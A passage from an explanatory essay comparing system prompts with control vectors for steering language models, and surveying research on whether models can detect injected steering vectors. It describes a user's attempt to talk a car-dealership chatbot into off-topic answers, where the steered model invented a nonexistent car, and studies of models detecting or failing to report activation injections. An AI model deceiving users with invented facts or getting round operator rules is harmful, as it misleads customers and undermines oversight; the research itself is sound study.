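Mishra and colleagues also present their result as an objection to Bigelow and colleagues' Bayesian account, in which examples and vectors both change the model's belief in a concept. But that account predicts the probabilities of answers, and two different states of the model can give the same probability, so both findings could be correct.

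### What a prompt can carry and a vector can't

A prompt can give the model new information, such as the fact that a customer's parcel will arrive on Friday. A vector made from contrastive pairs can't easily do this, because subtracting and averaging remove such details.

Subramani and colleagues showed with trained vectors that a vector can hold a whole sentence. But making a model write a sentence doesn't necessarily let it use the information in that sentence. If a customer asks whether a parcel will arrive before a birthday on Saturday, a model with the delivery date in its prompt can work out the answer. A vector that makes the model write "Your parcel will arrive on Friday" may produce that sentence whatever the customer asks.

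A prompt can also give reasons for a view, and the model can quote them, compare them with other reasons or find flaws in them. A vector can make the model more likely to express the view, but it doesn't supply any reasons. When Vogel added a left-wing vector to Mistral and asked it about itself, the reply described the model as "a systemic oppression and inequality distributional wealth exploiter". The vector added political vocabulary, but the reply contained no argument and didn't make sense.

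Some instructions contain a value, such as the number in "write three sections". Tripling the coefficient of a vector for sections only makes sections more likely. It doesn't set the number to three. A user could make a separate vector for each number, but the number of vectors grows quickly when an instruction has several values. Ten section counts, ten lengths and 14 languages give 1,400 combinations. With a prompt, the user can express any of them by changing a few words.

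For format instructions that don't fit a single direction, Heyman and Vandeputte suggest trying several directions at once. That might help, but it wouldn't by itself give the model the number the user wants.

Conditional rules are even harder to reproduce with a vector. Suppose a company wants formal replies to customers and casual ones to staff. A constant formality vector pushes both kinds of reply the same way. Heyman and Vandeputte's token-specific vector can respond to a simple condition, because its strength depends on the activation, but it pushes in only one direction. The company could use two vectors and write a program that applies the rule by choosing between them, but a prompt can state the whole rule in one sentence.

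### Resisting later text

Vogel thinks that talking a model out of a control vector is "at best, incredibly difficult", because the vector acts on every token and the user can't distract the model from it. Vogel's example is a chatbot for a car dealership. Vogel made the vector by contrasting an assistant interested only in cars with a random person who talks about anything. In the system prompt, Vogel told Mistral to refuse questions unrelated to cars. The user then said they liked cars, asked for the name of the seventh planet, and insisted that the question was car-related.

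With the system prompt alone, Mistral answered the question incorrectly. When the vector was added, it described the seventh car in its inventory, a "2018 Ford Must". The user's trick failed, but Mistral didn't follow the rule, which told it to refuse. Instead, it changed the subject and invented a car, which could cause more trouble for a real dealership than an answer about planets. The rule was conditional, but the vector only made the model more likely to talk about cars.

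This is a single exchange, so the best systematic evidence is still Wu, Yu and colleagues' test. In that test, trained vectors withstood users' attempts to override the rules much better than a system prompt did. But in Bigelow and colleagues' account, enough examples in the prompt can outweigh a vector.

A control vector's resistance to prompts can also be a disadvantage. A customer who has just had a car accident might ask a cheerful chatbot to be more serious. If a system prompt made the chatbot cheerful, the model can weigh the request against that instruction, but a vector keeps pushing the model to be cheerful until the developer lowers the coefficient.

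### Can a model tell that it is being steered?

A model can often quote an instruction from its prompt when asked, but a control vector adds no text to quote, so the model could only report it by detecting a change in its own activations. Lindsey tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) by telling models that someone might inject "thoughts" into their activations, then adding a vector for a concept in some trials. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, sometimes noticed the vector and named the concept. In one case, it reported an injected thought about capital letters before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

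Open models rarely report injected vectors without special training. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that they reported between 0% and 8.1% of the vectors.

But a model may detect more than it reports. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that normally denied any injection. Its activations showed clear signs of detection, but these signs faded in the last layers. When the researchers added a document to the prompt arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate of reported injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The model also got better at telling nine concepts apart, although it still conveyed only about a third of the information needed to identify them perfectly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*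 (2026) likewise argues that models have more of this ability than they show by default.

A model may report an injection without having noticed one. According to *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), adding a concept vector to Llama 3.1 8B makes it more likely to answer "yes" to almost any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), found that open models could detect that something was unusual but often named the wrong concept.

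In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models can tell a vector from a prompt. In some trials they injected a vector, and in others they used only text to push the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection when there was only text, even though their instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect an unusual state, whatever caused it. Prompts and vectors may therefore leave a model in different states without it being able to report which one is acting on it.

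Training makes detection much more reliable. Rivera and Africa fine-tuned their seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the vectors and named the right concept in 71.2% of trials, with no false alarms. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. In Gemma 2 9B, detection rose sharply with the vector's strength, from 0% at a coefficient of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

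The trained models recognised certain directions rather than steering in general. Rivera and Africa had trained them on difference-in-means vectors, and Gemma correctly rejected random vectors of the same length 94% of the time. It also detected only 1% of vectors made with PCA, because these pointed in quite different directions from the training vectors. A model trained on PCA vectors might detect those instead.

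In these experiments, Rivera and Africa added vectors for concepts such as "London" at a single token, so the results are weaker evidence about a mild formality vector acting on a whole reply. The training also lowered Gemma's scores from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on GSM8K.

Detecting a vector didn't help the models resist it. Rivera and Africa asked factual questions while steering five of the models towards a wrong answer. All five gave the wrong answer more often after detection training, and in Gemma the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because strong steering often made the original models too incoherent to give a clear answer. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the answer the vector pushed them towards.
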